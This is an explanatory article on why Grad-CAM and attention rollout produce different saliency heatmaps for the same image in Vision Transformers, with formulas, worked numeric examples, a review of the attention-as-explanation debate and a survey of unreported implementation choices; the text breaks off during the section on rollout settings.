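# When Grad-CAM and attention rollout disagree about the same image

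## Image classifiers and the heatmaps that explain them

Grad-CAM and attention rollout are two methods for producing a heatmap (or saliency map), an overlay that scores each region of an image by its importance to a model's output. People who build or use image classifiers look at heatmaps to find out what a classification is based on. The two methods often disagree. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph of a dog and a cat "dog", Grad-CAM might mark the dog while attention rollout marks the cat, even though both heatmaps are calculated correctly from the same network and image.

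A classifier may label the image "dog" because of the dog's ears and muzzle. It may also rely on the lawn, if most of the dogs in its training pictures stood on grass, or even on the cat, if the cats in those pictures mostly sat next to dogs. In that last case the heatmap on the cat would be right, though it would look like an error. Most people who see the pair will prefer the heatmap on the dog because it matches the label, but that preference assumes the classifier used the dog, which is what the user wanted to check. The user can't check this just by looking at the two overlays.

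Looking at more examples does not help much either. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for programs that detect AI-generated pictures, points out that applied papers typically print a few heatmaps as illustrations, and that a reader cannot tell from these whether a heatmap is informative or merely favours certain positions in the frame. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method that marked the middle of every picture would often look right.

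### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number, the class score, for each class it can recognise. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. With two classes, and scores of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. Because the probabilities must add up to one, each one depends on all the scores. If the cat score dropped to 1 and the dog score stayed at 5, the probability of "dog" would rise to about 98%. A heatmap for a class's score can therefore differ from a heatmap for its probability. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used the score before softmax when they introduced the method in *Grad-CAM*.

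Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, the dominant kind of image classifier at the time. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter is a grid of learned weights that gives a high value wherever the pixels under it match its pattern, and its values across the picture form a feature map. Filters in the first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers apply their filters to the earlier feature maps and respond to larger things, such as parts of objects. Every feature map keeps the layout of the image, so a high value in its top left corner comes from somewhere near the top left of the picture. In VGG, one of the networks they studied, the last convolutional layer gives feature maps of 14 by 14 values. The layers after that mix all positions together and lose the layout. Grad-CAM therefore normally uses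 the last convolutional layer, because its features are the most specific ones that still have a place in the image.

Grad-CAM also needs a gradient, which measures how much one number changes when another changes slightly. If raising a single value in a feature map by 0.01, with the other values in that layer fixed, raises the dog score by 0.03, the gradient of the dog score with respect to that value is 3. If the score had gone down instead, the gradient would be negative, and the feature would count against "dog". Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks, computes all the gradients of the dog score in a single backward pass. Each output has its own gradients, so those of the cat score differ from those of the dog score. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes around the current image. Because the network is not linear, removing the feature entirely may not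 lower the score in proportion to its gradient.

### How a Vision Transformer works

A Vision Transformer (ViT) computes its class scores differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which applied the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, to pieces of an image instead of words. The model cuts the picture into square patches, commonly of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 768 numbers (256 pixels with three colour values each), which a learned linear projection converts into a vector called the patch token. The model then adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. Without position embeddings, the model would have no information about how the patches were arranged. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left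 them out, accuracy on a version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with five training examples per class fell from about 64% to 61%.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the version called ViT-Base, and in each layer they exchange information through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes the mechanism. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update one token, the layer multiplies its query with the key of every token, including its own, then scales the results and applies softmax to get weights that add up to one. The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the token on the dog's ear has a weight of 0.3 for the token on the muzzle, the muzzle's value is multiplied by 0.3 before it is added. The weight determines how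 much of a value is added, but not what the value contains or whether that counts for or against "dog".

Each layer runs this exchange several times in parallel. Each run is called a head and has its own learned projections. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single image. After the exchange, each token passes separately through a small feed-forward network. Both steps have a residual connection, which adds the step's output to the token's previous value so that earlier content is carried forward.

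After a few layers, a patch token holds information from many patches. Attention can connect any two patches in a single step, unlike a convolutional filter, which covers a small neighbourhood. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers spread their weights over most of the image, as did most heads in the second half of the network. At layer 12, a token that started as the dog's ear still has the same position in the sequence, but part of its content may have come from the cat. This matters for any heatmap that treats a late patch token as its original patch.

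The class score comes from one additional token, the classification token (CLS). It starts as the same learned vector for every picture and takes part in attention alongside the patch tokens. In a standard ViT, the final classifier receives only this token, and the last layer's 196 patch tokens go unused. Anything in the picture that affects the score must therefore reach the classification token through attention, which is the main reason to think attention weights might explain a ViT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the patch tokens instead of using a classification token, and this performed about equally well once they had adjusted the learning rate. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that many ViT-based models do not rely on a classification token, and that a heatmap method may then have to combine the tokens differently.

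### What a heatmap should show

A heatmap reduces all of this to one number per region. People usually read it to mean that the class score depends on the bright regions and hardly at all on the dark ones. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of heatmaps for breast MRI scans, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) state that an explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region.

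There is normally no correct heatmap to compare a classifier's heatmap with. The classifier itself can be tested because the photograph comes with a label, which either matches the output or does not. Testing the heatmap the same way would require a record of the regions the score depended on, and a network the size of ViT-Base, with 86 million parameters, does not supply one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, named this lack of ground truth as the reason comparing methods had remained so difficult. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) still gave the same reason in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*.

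Researchers have often fallen back on judging heatmaps against outlines drawn by people. One common test, the pointing game, counts a hit when the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside the object that an annotator has marked. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) objects that this compares the heatmap with the expected answer, which is wrong whenever the model depends on something unexpected. Finding such cases is one of the main reasons for making heatmaps, so the objection seems hard to answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller describe the same habit as a confirmation bias. An alternative is to build artificial tasks in which the experimenter controls what the model uses, which is not possible with ordinary photographs of dogs and cats. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* does this with simulated images. In one task, the model identifies a letter from two boxes, so a correct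 heatmap would have to mark both.

Three properties of heatmaps are easy to confuse. Agreement is how similar two heatmaps are, whether or not either is correct. Plausibility is how well a heatmap matches what a person expects, such as the outline of the object. Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language models, calls it dangerous to conflate plausibility and faithfulness, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when the explanation has legal consequences. In the example of the dog and the cat, agreement is low and the heatmap on the dog is more plausible. We can't tell how faithful either heatmap is without intervening on the model or the image, for example by removing each animal in turn and recording the score.

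### Where the two methods come from

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping, an earlier technique that worked only for convolutional networks of one particular design. Selvaraju and colleagues removed this restriction by using gradients to estimate how much each feature map counts towards a chosen class, without altering or retraining the network. Grad-CAM is class-specific, meaning that the heatmap depends on the class the user asks about. The first figure in their paper shows a dog and a cat, and the heatmap for "boxer" covers the dog while the one for "tiger cat" covers the cat.

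Abnar and Zuidema (2020) developed attention rollout for text models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They were concerned that a transformer mixes information from different words as it passes through the layers, so that attention weights in the upper layers no longer correspond to particular words. Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace the weights back to the input. They tested it on a small six-layer model that reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural. They estimated each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and measuring the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The average rank correlation with these importance scores was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout.

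That is a large improvement, but it comes from a small model and a single grammatical task. Abnar and Zuidema also compared rollout with input gradients. The correlation was 0.54 for the small model and only 0.13 for DistilBERT, a pretrained language model they tested on sentence sentiment. They advised caution in interpreting the weights because the method makes many simplifying assumptions about how information flows.

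Researchers began using rollout on images almost at once. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it for the attention maps in the paper that introduced the ViT, and it needed little change because a ViT has attention matrices, just as a language model does. Grad-CAM needed more work because a ViT has no convolutional feature maps, so researchers have to choose a replacement for them. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made an early attempt with the last attention layer of ViT-Base, as a baseline for their own method. Using Grad-CAM on ViTs has since become common. Wall and colleagues searched only a few publicly accessible venues and found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to ViTs or models built on them.

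Chefer and colleagues also come closest to the dog-and-cat case. They took images containing two objects of different classes and produced a heatmap for each class. Among the existing methods they showed, only Grad-CAM gave heatmaps that clearly changed with the class, though they did not find its results convincing. Rollout is class-agnostic, so it gives the same heatmap for an image whether the user asks about "dog" or "cat".

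## How the two heatmaps are computed and why they come apart

Most disagreements between Grad-CAM and attention rollout arise because the methods use different quantities from the same classifier. Grad-CAM combines the features of one layer with the gradient of one class's score. Attention rollout uses only attention weights, from every layer.

### Grad-CAM step by step

The user first chooses a class, such as "dog", and a layer of the network. In a convolutional network the layer holds a stack of feature maps, or channels, each with one value per position. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the dog score with respect to every one of those values. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each channel over all positions, so that each channel ends up with a single weight:

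αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i)

Here y is the score of the chosen class before softmax, Aₖ(i) is the value of channel k at position i, and Z is the number of positions. A channel with a positive weight counts towards "dog", and one with a negative weight counts against it. Grad-CAM then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together at each position, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

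heatmap(i) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i))

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU so that the heatmap would show only what raises the chosen class's score. They expected the negative regions to belong mostly to other classes. Without the ReLU, their heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately.

At this stage the heatmap is as coarse as the layer it came from, which in VGG means 14 by 14 values. Each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Software enlarges the heatmap to the size of the picture by interpolating between neighbouring values, and its soft outline comes largely from this step. The software usually also rescales the heatmap so that the brightest point is 1. This hides how large the values were, so a class with very little support in the image can get a heatmap as bright as that of the predicted class.

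On a ViT, the patch tokens replace the positions, and the 768 numbers in each token replace the channels. Wall and colleagues write out this version, which leaves out the classification token, averages the gradients over the patch tokens, and arranges the resulting sums in the same grid as the patches.

However, the user can't take the patch tokens after the last layer, because the final classifier does not use them. Chefer and colleagues point out that the gradients for these tokens are zero, so the heatmap would be blank. One common solution is to take the tokens just before the last layer's attention step, where they can still affect the classification token.

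### Attention rollout step by step

Rollout starts from the tables of attention weights. In ViT-Base, each table has 197 rows and 197 columns, one for each of the 196 patches and one for the classification token. Each row lists the attention weights from one token to every token, including itself, and these weights add up to one.

Rollout first averages the attention tables of the 12 heads in each layer into one matrix A, a choice Abnar and Zuidema made for simplicity. A head that attends to the dog and a head that attends to the cat therefore count equally, even if the rest of the network uses one head's output much more.

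The next step accounts for the residual connection. If V stands for the contents of all the tokens, Abnar and Zuidema approximate the new contents as V + AV, which equals (A + I)V. The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so it represents each token keeping what it already had. The rows of A + I add up to two, and halving brings them back to one:

B = ½A + ½I

Rollout then multiplies these matrices across the layers, with later layers on the left. For a model with 12 layers:

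R = B₁₂ × B₁₁ × … × B₁

The heatmap is the classification token's row of R. Software drops the token's entry for itself, arranges the other 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid, and enlarges the grid as it does for Grad-CAM.

Abnar and Zuidema explain the multiplication by treating each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. They multiply the weights along a path through several layers to find how much information arrives by that path. Many paths can lead from the same patch to the classification token, so they add up the results for all of them, and matrix multiplication carries out both steps.

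Some papers, including Chefer et al. and *GMAR* (2025), write the formula with A + I and don't halve the sum. This doubles each layer's matrix, so with 12 layers every number in R becomes 4,096 times larger. The heatmap looks the same after rescaling.

### An example with four patches

Suppose a small ViT has two layers with one head each and splits a picture into four patches, which show a dog, a cat, grass and sky. In layer 1, the classification token gives these patches attention weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and each patch attends only to itself. In layer 2, the classification token gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

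After we add the identity matrix and halve the result, the classification token's row in layer 1 has weights of 0.1, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1 for the patches and 0.5 for the token itself. Its row in layer 2 has 0.1, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 for the patches and 0.5 for itself. Information from the cat patch can reach the classification token by two routes. It can move to the token in layer 1 and stay there through layer 2, which contributes 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Or it can stay in the cat patch through layer 1 and move to the token in layer 2, which contributes 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The cat patch's total is 0.325.

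The same calculation gives 0.15 for the dog, 0.175 for the grass and 0.10 for the sky. The remaining 0.25 stays on the classification token. The patches' attention in layer 2 makes no difference, because none of the information they gather there reaches the classifier.

For Grad-CAM, suppose the patch tokens have two channels just before the attention step of layer 2. The dog patch has features (2, 0), the cat (0, 3), the grass (0.5, 0.5) and the sky (0, 0). Suppose averaging the gradients of the dog score gives channel weights of 1 and −0.5. The dog patch's Grad-CAM value is then 2 × 1 + 0 × (−0.5) = 2. The cat patch gets 0 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0. For the class "cat", suppose the weights are −0.5 and 1.

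| Patch | Features | Rollout | Grad-CAM for "dog" | Grad-CAM for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 0) | 0.15 | 2 | 0 |
| Cat | (0, 3) | 0.325 | 0 | 3 |
| Grass | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sky | (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Rollout highlights the cat whichever class the user asks about, and it scores the grass higher than the dog. Grad-CAM highlights the dog for "dog" and the cat for "cat". So for the same image and network, the two heatmaps disagree when the user asks about "dog" but agree on the brightest patch when the user asks about "cat".

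### Rollout has no target class

Rollout uses nothing that comes after the last attention step. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a different method for explaining transformers, notes that rollout disregards the model's output distribution. If someone swapped the dog and cat outputs of the final classifier, every "dog" prediction would become "cat", but rollout would still give the same heatmap. Grad-CAM starts from one of the outputs, so the swap would also swap its dog and cat heatmaps.

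This matters most when the image contains evidence for more than one class. If the dog were alone on the grass, both methods could highlight it, and the user would have no reason to notice that only Grad-CAM's heatmap was specific to "dog". If there is also a cat in the picture, the network may attend to it as evidence for "cat", as evidence against "dog", or without making much use of it. Rollout gives the cat a high score in all three cases.

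Abnar and Zuidema themselves suggested adjusting the attention weights with gradients in future work. Gradient attention rollout does this. For every attention weight, it computes the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that weight, multiplies the two, and sets negative products to zero. It then averages the heads, adds the identity and multiplies the layers as before. With G for the gradients, the matrix for one layer is:

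B = I + average over heads of ReLU(G × A)

In this formula, G × A multiplies the two tables entry by entry. *GMAR* (gradient-driven multi-head attention rollout) belongs to this family. In the four-patch example, if a little more attention to the cat in layer 2 would lower the dog score, the gradient is negative. The product then becomes zero, which removes the path that supplied 0.25 of the cat's 0.325. The path stays in the heatmap for "cat", where the gradient is likely to be positive.

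The gradient of an attention weight also carries information that the weight itself lacks. It depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies and on whether adding more of that vector would raise the class score. Multiplying gradient-weighted layers together is harder to justify, because the gradient for a weight in layer 1 already includes its effects through all later layers, and the multiplication applies those layers a second time.

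Chefer and colleagues proposed another class-specific fix. Their method gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passes this relevance back through the network, including the feed-forward networks and residual connections, keeping the total at 1. It multiplies each attention weight's share of the relevance by that weight's gradient, keeps the positive products, averages them across heads and adds the identity matrix. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout. The main change from gradient attention rollout is that this method uses relevance instead of attention weights.

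### What attention weights leave out

The approximation V + AV assumes that each token's content is passed on unchanged. A real layer passes on value vectors, and a further learned projection then combines the heads. If the cat's value vector is short, a weight of 0.5 on it may add less to the classification token than a weight of 0.1 on a long vector. *Order in the Court* (2021), a study of disagreement among explanation methods for text models, lists an analysis that accounts for the size of the transformed vectors as one of the proposed improvements to raw attention.

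The direction of the value vector also matters. Attention weights are never negative, so rollout can't separate a patch that raises the dog score from one that lowers it. Chefer and colleagues add that positive and negative contributions may cancel out in the network, while rollout still counts both.

Together with Grad-CAM's ReLU, this can produce the conflict in the example. The cat patch counts against "dog", and its value before the ReLU is −1.5. Grad-CAM shows it as 0, the same as the empty sky, while rollout makes it the brightest patch. A user who saw only the two heatmaps would not learn that the cat lowers the dog score, because neither can show negative evidence.

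Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks. These networks can strengthen, weaken or transform the information in a token before the next layer uses it, although they do not move information between patches.

The halving is also an approximation. It assumes that every token in every layer keeps half of its old content and takes the other half from attention. In practice, the proportions depend on how large the old vector is compared with the attention output, and they can differ between tokens. Over many layers, the assumption can have a large effect. If the classification token received almost no attention from any token, including itself, throughout a 12-layer model, rollout would attribute only about 0.02% of its final content to its own starting vector, regardless of the actual proportions.

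*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies rollout to transformers that predict a single number, states this limit. It uses words such as "influence" and "information flow" only for what the rollout matrices describe, not for how the transformer's hidden states change. Many captions under rollout heatmaps would be more accurate with the same restriction.

There is still a reasonable case for rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that a ViT moves information to its classifier partly through its attention matrices, so a method that reads them stays closer to the model's own computation than a gradient-based method applied afterwards. This is a good argument for treating rollout as a summary of routing, though it doesn't show which patches changed the score. A weight of zero on every path would rule a patch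 out, but softmax never gives exactly zero, and a long value vector can make up for a small weight.

### What Grad-CAM loses by averaging

Grad-CAM has a different weakness because it uses the same channel weights at every position. A feature may raise the dog score in one part of the picture and have no effect in another, but averaging the gradients loses this difference.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that Grad-CAM can highlight places the network did not use as a result. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each feature value by the gradient at its own position and then adds up the channels:

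heatmap(i) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i) × Aₖ(i)

In an invented network with one channel and two positions, the last convolutional layer feeds into a single fully connected layer. The channel has a value of 4 on the lawn and 2 on the dog. The fully connected layer multiplies the lawn value by 0 and the dog value by 2, so the dog score is 0 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 4, plus a constant, and all of the 4 comes from the dog. The gradients are therefore 0 and 2. Grad-CAM multiplies both values by the average gradient, 1, which gives the lawn 4 and the dog 2, so the lawn is brighter. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient, which gives the lawn 0 and the dog 4.

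Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM recovers the terms that a network adds up to get its score, but only for convolutional networks that end in one fully connected layer, with HiResCAM applied to the last convolutional layer. The proof is about positions in that layer, each of which draws on a larger area of the picture.

The criticism does not apply to ResNet, DenseNet and many other well-known convolutional networks, which average each feature map into one number before the final layer. Every position in a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the older class activation mapping therefore all give the same heatmap. To compare the methods experimentally, Draelos and Carin had to alter a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to stop them averaging the feature maps.

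They trained the altered networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes, and measured how far each heatmap was from the locations the network had used. The distance was 0 for HiResCAM on every class, and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM. Only the Grad-CAM result is informative, because the HiResCAM heatmap defines the locations used on these networks, so its zeros follow from the proof.

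Draelos and Carin also asked online workers to compare 250 pairs of heatmaps without telling them which method produced each one. For most classes, the workers more often described the Grad-CAM heatmap as larger, smoother and more focused on the labelled object. For "dog", they judged Grad-CAM's heatmap more focused on the object in 53% of answers and HiResCAM's in 26%. The averaging had apparently spread the heatmap over more of the object than the network relied on, which made it look better. This effect was a drawback in chest CT scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

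On a ViT, averaging the gradients also discards the differences in attention between patches in the last attention layer, and rollout is built from such differences. Just before that layer's attention step, a patch token can affect the score only through the classification token's attention to it. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the gradient at each patch is therefore proportional to its weight. In the four-patch example, the gradient at the cat, with a weight of 0.5, is 2.5 times the gradient at the dog, with a weight of 0.2. Grad-CAM replaces both with the same average, so a patch with strong dog features can be bright in Grad-CAM even if the classification token gives it almost no attention.

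HiResCAM's multiplication would keep these differences, but its guarantee does not cover ViTs. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that produced class-specific heatmaps with such a guarantee for an arbitrary network.

### One layer against all layers

Grad-CAM uses a single layer, so on a ViT it can miss information that reached the classification token earlier. In the example, it uses the patch tokens just before the attention step of layer 2. By then the classification token has already taken content from the patches in layer 1. That content can affect the score, but Grad-CAM drops the classification token, so its heatmap leaves out this contribution. Rollout includes it, and it makes up 0.05 of the dog's 0.15 and 0.075 of the grass's 0.175.

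The two methods also differ in how they treat content that moves between patches. The example leaves this out because its layer 1 patches attend only to themselves, but in a real ViT patches exchange content in every layer. Suppose information about the cat has moved into the grass token by layer 11. Grad-CAM marks the grass because the grass token now contains cat features, while rollout follows the attention weights back and assigns part of that token's content to the cat patch. Rollout was developed to trace content this way, and it has an advantage over Grad-CAM here if the attention weights describe the movement reasonably well.

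Moving Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, where the tokens have mixed less, may make it worse at separating classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that on ResNets, Grad-CAM separated classes much less clearly in shallower layers. They also describe the channel weights as a partial linear approximation of the network after the chosen layer, and an earlier layer leaves more of the network to approximate.

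### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language-model researchers had argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output before anyone applied rollout to images. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text models with a single attention layer. Most of their results come from BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention weights explained the output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs.

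Neither held consistently. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradient, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average was 0.37. When they instead compared attention with a ranking by how much the output changed when each word was removed, the average was about 0.3. Gradients and word removal agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

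Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if two heatmaps fit the same output equally well, we can't say that either one shows which words were responsible.

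Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had instead searched for new weights for each text separately, independently of those parameters. An average film review in their data has 179 words and the model's output is a single number, so many combinations of weights can be expected to lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

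Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest replaced the learned attention with equal weights for all words. On two of the news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On one, it fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that a dataset on which the model doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. They also retrained the models from different random starting points to see how much attention normally varies, and on one of the medical datasets it varied considerably.

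In another test, they gave a trained BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, the simpler model reached an F1 score of 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 when it learned its own weights, and 0.404 with equal weights. The BiLSTM's attention weights therefore contained some information about word importance that was useful outside the original model.

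In their last test, they searched again for alternative weights under stricter conditions. They trained a complete second model to give the same outputs as the first with attention weights as different as possible. This often worked. On the film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original, with clearly different attention. But the simpler model usually performed poorly when given weights from models trained this way. On film reviews it scored 0.700 with them, compared with 0.863 with equal weights.

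The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their own results should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the one faithful account. A user who compares Grad-CAM with rollout to find out what the classifier depended on wants a faithful explanation, so Jain and Wallace's warning largely stands. Their stronger claim, that attention weights provide no meaningful explanation, fits poorly with how well the weights worked as guides.

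Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar middle position by changing the attention weights in trained text classifiers. Larger weights tended to affect the output more, but in many cases a ranking based on gradients predicted the effect better than the weights' size did. This gives some support to gradient attention rollout, which uses both gradients and attention weights.

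None of these three studies tested rollout or images, so their numbers do not carry over to heatmaps from a ViT. One of Jain and Wallace's comparisons is still suggestive. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the average correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A BiLSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before attention is applied. If this mixing weakens the link between attention and importance, a ViT should have the same problem, since its tokens mix in every layer. Rollout corrects for the mixing that attention weights can describe, but not for how the value vectors and feed-forward networks change the content. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still calls the difference between attention as a mechanism and as an explanation an active research question.

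## The many versions of each method

The formulas for Grad-CAM and attention rollout leave several choices to whoever writes the software. Two people can therefore apply the same method to the same image and ViT and get different heatmaps. Part of the disagreement between a Grad-CAM heatmap and a rollout heatmap may come from these choices, which published papers often don't report.

### How papers report Grad-CAM on a ViT

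Wall and colleagues checked how often this happens with Grad-CAM. On 17 April 2026, they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onward that mentioned both Grad-CAM and Vision Transformers. They kept the roughly 550 papers available from the open-access archive of the Computer Vision Foundation, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, or the journal IEEE Access. They screened these by hand for papers that actually applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a ViT or a model built on one. If such a paper clearly relied on an earlier work for its version of Grad-CAM, they added that work too. They read all 175 of the resulting papers.

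| What the paper offered in support of using Grad-CAM on a ViT | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Its own justification, or earlier work on ViTs that it followed | 26 |
| Earlier work on ViTs, without stating that it followed it | 18 |
| Only a software library, pytorch-grad-cam | 17 |
| Nothing | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described their own version and the other 13 used one of those. Eight of them used the version from ALBEF, a model that matches images with text, while nine of the 13 versions appeared only in the paper that described them. There is no standard version for a reader to assume when a paper gives no details.

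In 135 of the 175 papers, the heatmaps were only illustrations. Another 23 used them as part of a larger system, for example to choose which patches to mask. In those papers, an unstated setting can change the results as well as the heatmaps.

The counts cover only three sources, and Wall and colleagues often had to interpret vague descriptions. Some authors may have chosen their settings carefully but not reported them. The audit did not test whether the heatmaps were faithful, and a fully described version of Grad-CAM can still give a poor heatmap.

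### The choices in Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM needs features that correspond to positions in the image, and every ViT layer has several candidates. Wall and colleagues distinguish six, ordered by when they are computed within the layer. A step called layer normalisation rescales each token before the attention step and again before the feed-forward network.

| Feature | Can its patch values in the last layer affect the class score? |
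|---|---|
| Tokens after the first normalisation | Yes, through attention |
| Attention weights | Only those in the classification token's row |
| Output of each head | No |
| Tokens after the second normalisation | No |
| Output of the feed-forward network | No |
| Tokens at the end of the layer | No |

Heatmaps from the final layer can come out nearly blank if they use features marked "No" in the second column. The patch tokens have zero gradients at these points, including the end of the last layer, because tokens exchange no information after the last attention step. Averaging these gradients over the patches gives every channel a weight of zero, even if the classifier is highly confident. The pytorch-grad-cam library avoids this problem by using the tokens after the first normalisation.

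Some versions of Grad-CAM take the channel weights from the classification token's gradients instead of averaging the gradients over the patches. The token's gradients are not zero in the last layer, so the heatmap is no longer blank. But if the features come from after the last attention step, the patch values used in the heatmap never reach the classifier. A bright patch then has high values in the channels that counted towards "dog" in the classification token, but the patch's own values at that point did not affect the score.

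Attention weights have no channels like those of a token, so Grad-CAM has to be computed differently on them. Several papers multiply each weight by its gradient, average over the heads, and call the result Grad-CAM, but this is closer to a single layer of gradient attention rollout than to the formula of Selvaraju and colleagues. Wall and colleagues consider the Grad-CAM baseline of Chefer and colleagues closest to Grad-CAM applied to attention weights, and note that its description leaves out how it treats the heads. The baseline's unconvincing heatmaps are therefore evidence about one version of Grad-CAM on a ViT, and another version might have done better or worse.

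When the features come from separate heads, the map also depends on whether the software combines the heads before or after applying ReLU. Suppose two heads give the dog patch values of 3 and −2 and the grass patch values of 1 and 1. Adding the heads first gives the dog 1 and the grass 2, so the grass is brighter. Applying ReLU to each head first turns the −2 into 0, which gives the dog 3 and leaves the grass at 2, so the dog is brighter.

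Versions of Grad-CAM can even differ in how they average the gradients. Wall and colleagues describe a lung nodule classifier whose developers averaged the gradients within each token, giving one weight per patch instead of one per channel. A version for CLIP, another model that matches images with text, takes the gradient of the probability after softmax instead of the raw score.

Wall and colleagues estimate that a single ViT-B/16, the ViT-Base model with 16-pixel patches, yields well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM-style heatmaps for one image and class. Combining 12 layers, six features and two sources of gradients gives 144 heatmaps, and the raw attention weights of each layer add 12 more. For a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the model classified correctly, some heatmaps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle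 layers often gave more plausible heatmaps than the last layer.

One photograph shows how much freedom an author has in choosing a version, but not which version is best. An author who tries a few layers and prints the most convincing heatmap has selected for plausibility, perhaps without noticing. A reader who sees only "we used Grad-CAM" can't tell whether this happened.

### The choices in rollout

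Rollout has fewer settings, and the first is how to combine the heads. Abnar and Zuidema used the mean, but some software also offers the maximum and the minimum. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) describes these options in a package by Gildenblat, which the study used on DeiT, a variant of the ViT. The choice can change which patch is brightest, as in this invented layer with two heads:

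| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 | **0.55** | 0.05 |
| Cat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| Grass | 0.15 | 0.50 | **0.325** | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The mean is highest for the grass. The maximum is highest for the dog, because one head attends to it strongly, and the minimum is highest for the cat, the only patch that gets a fair amount of attention from both heads.

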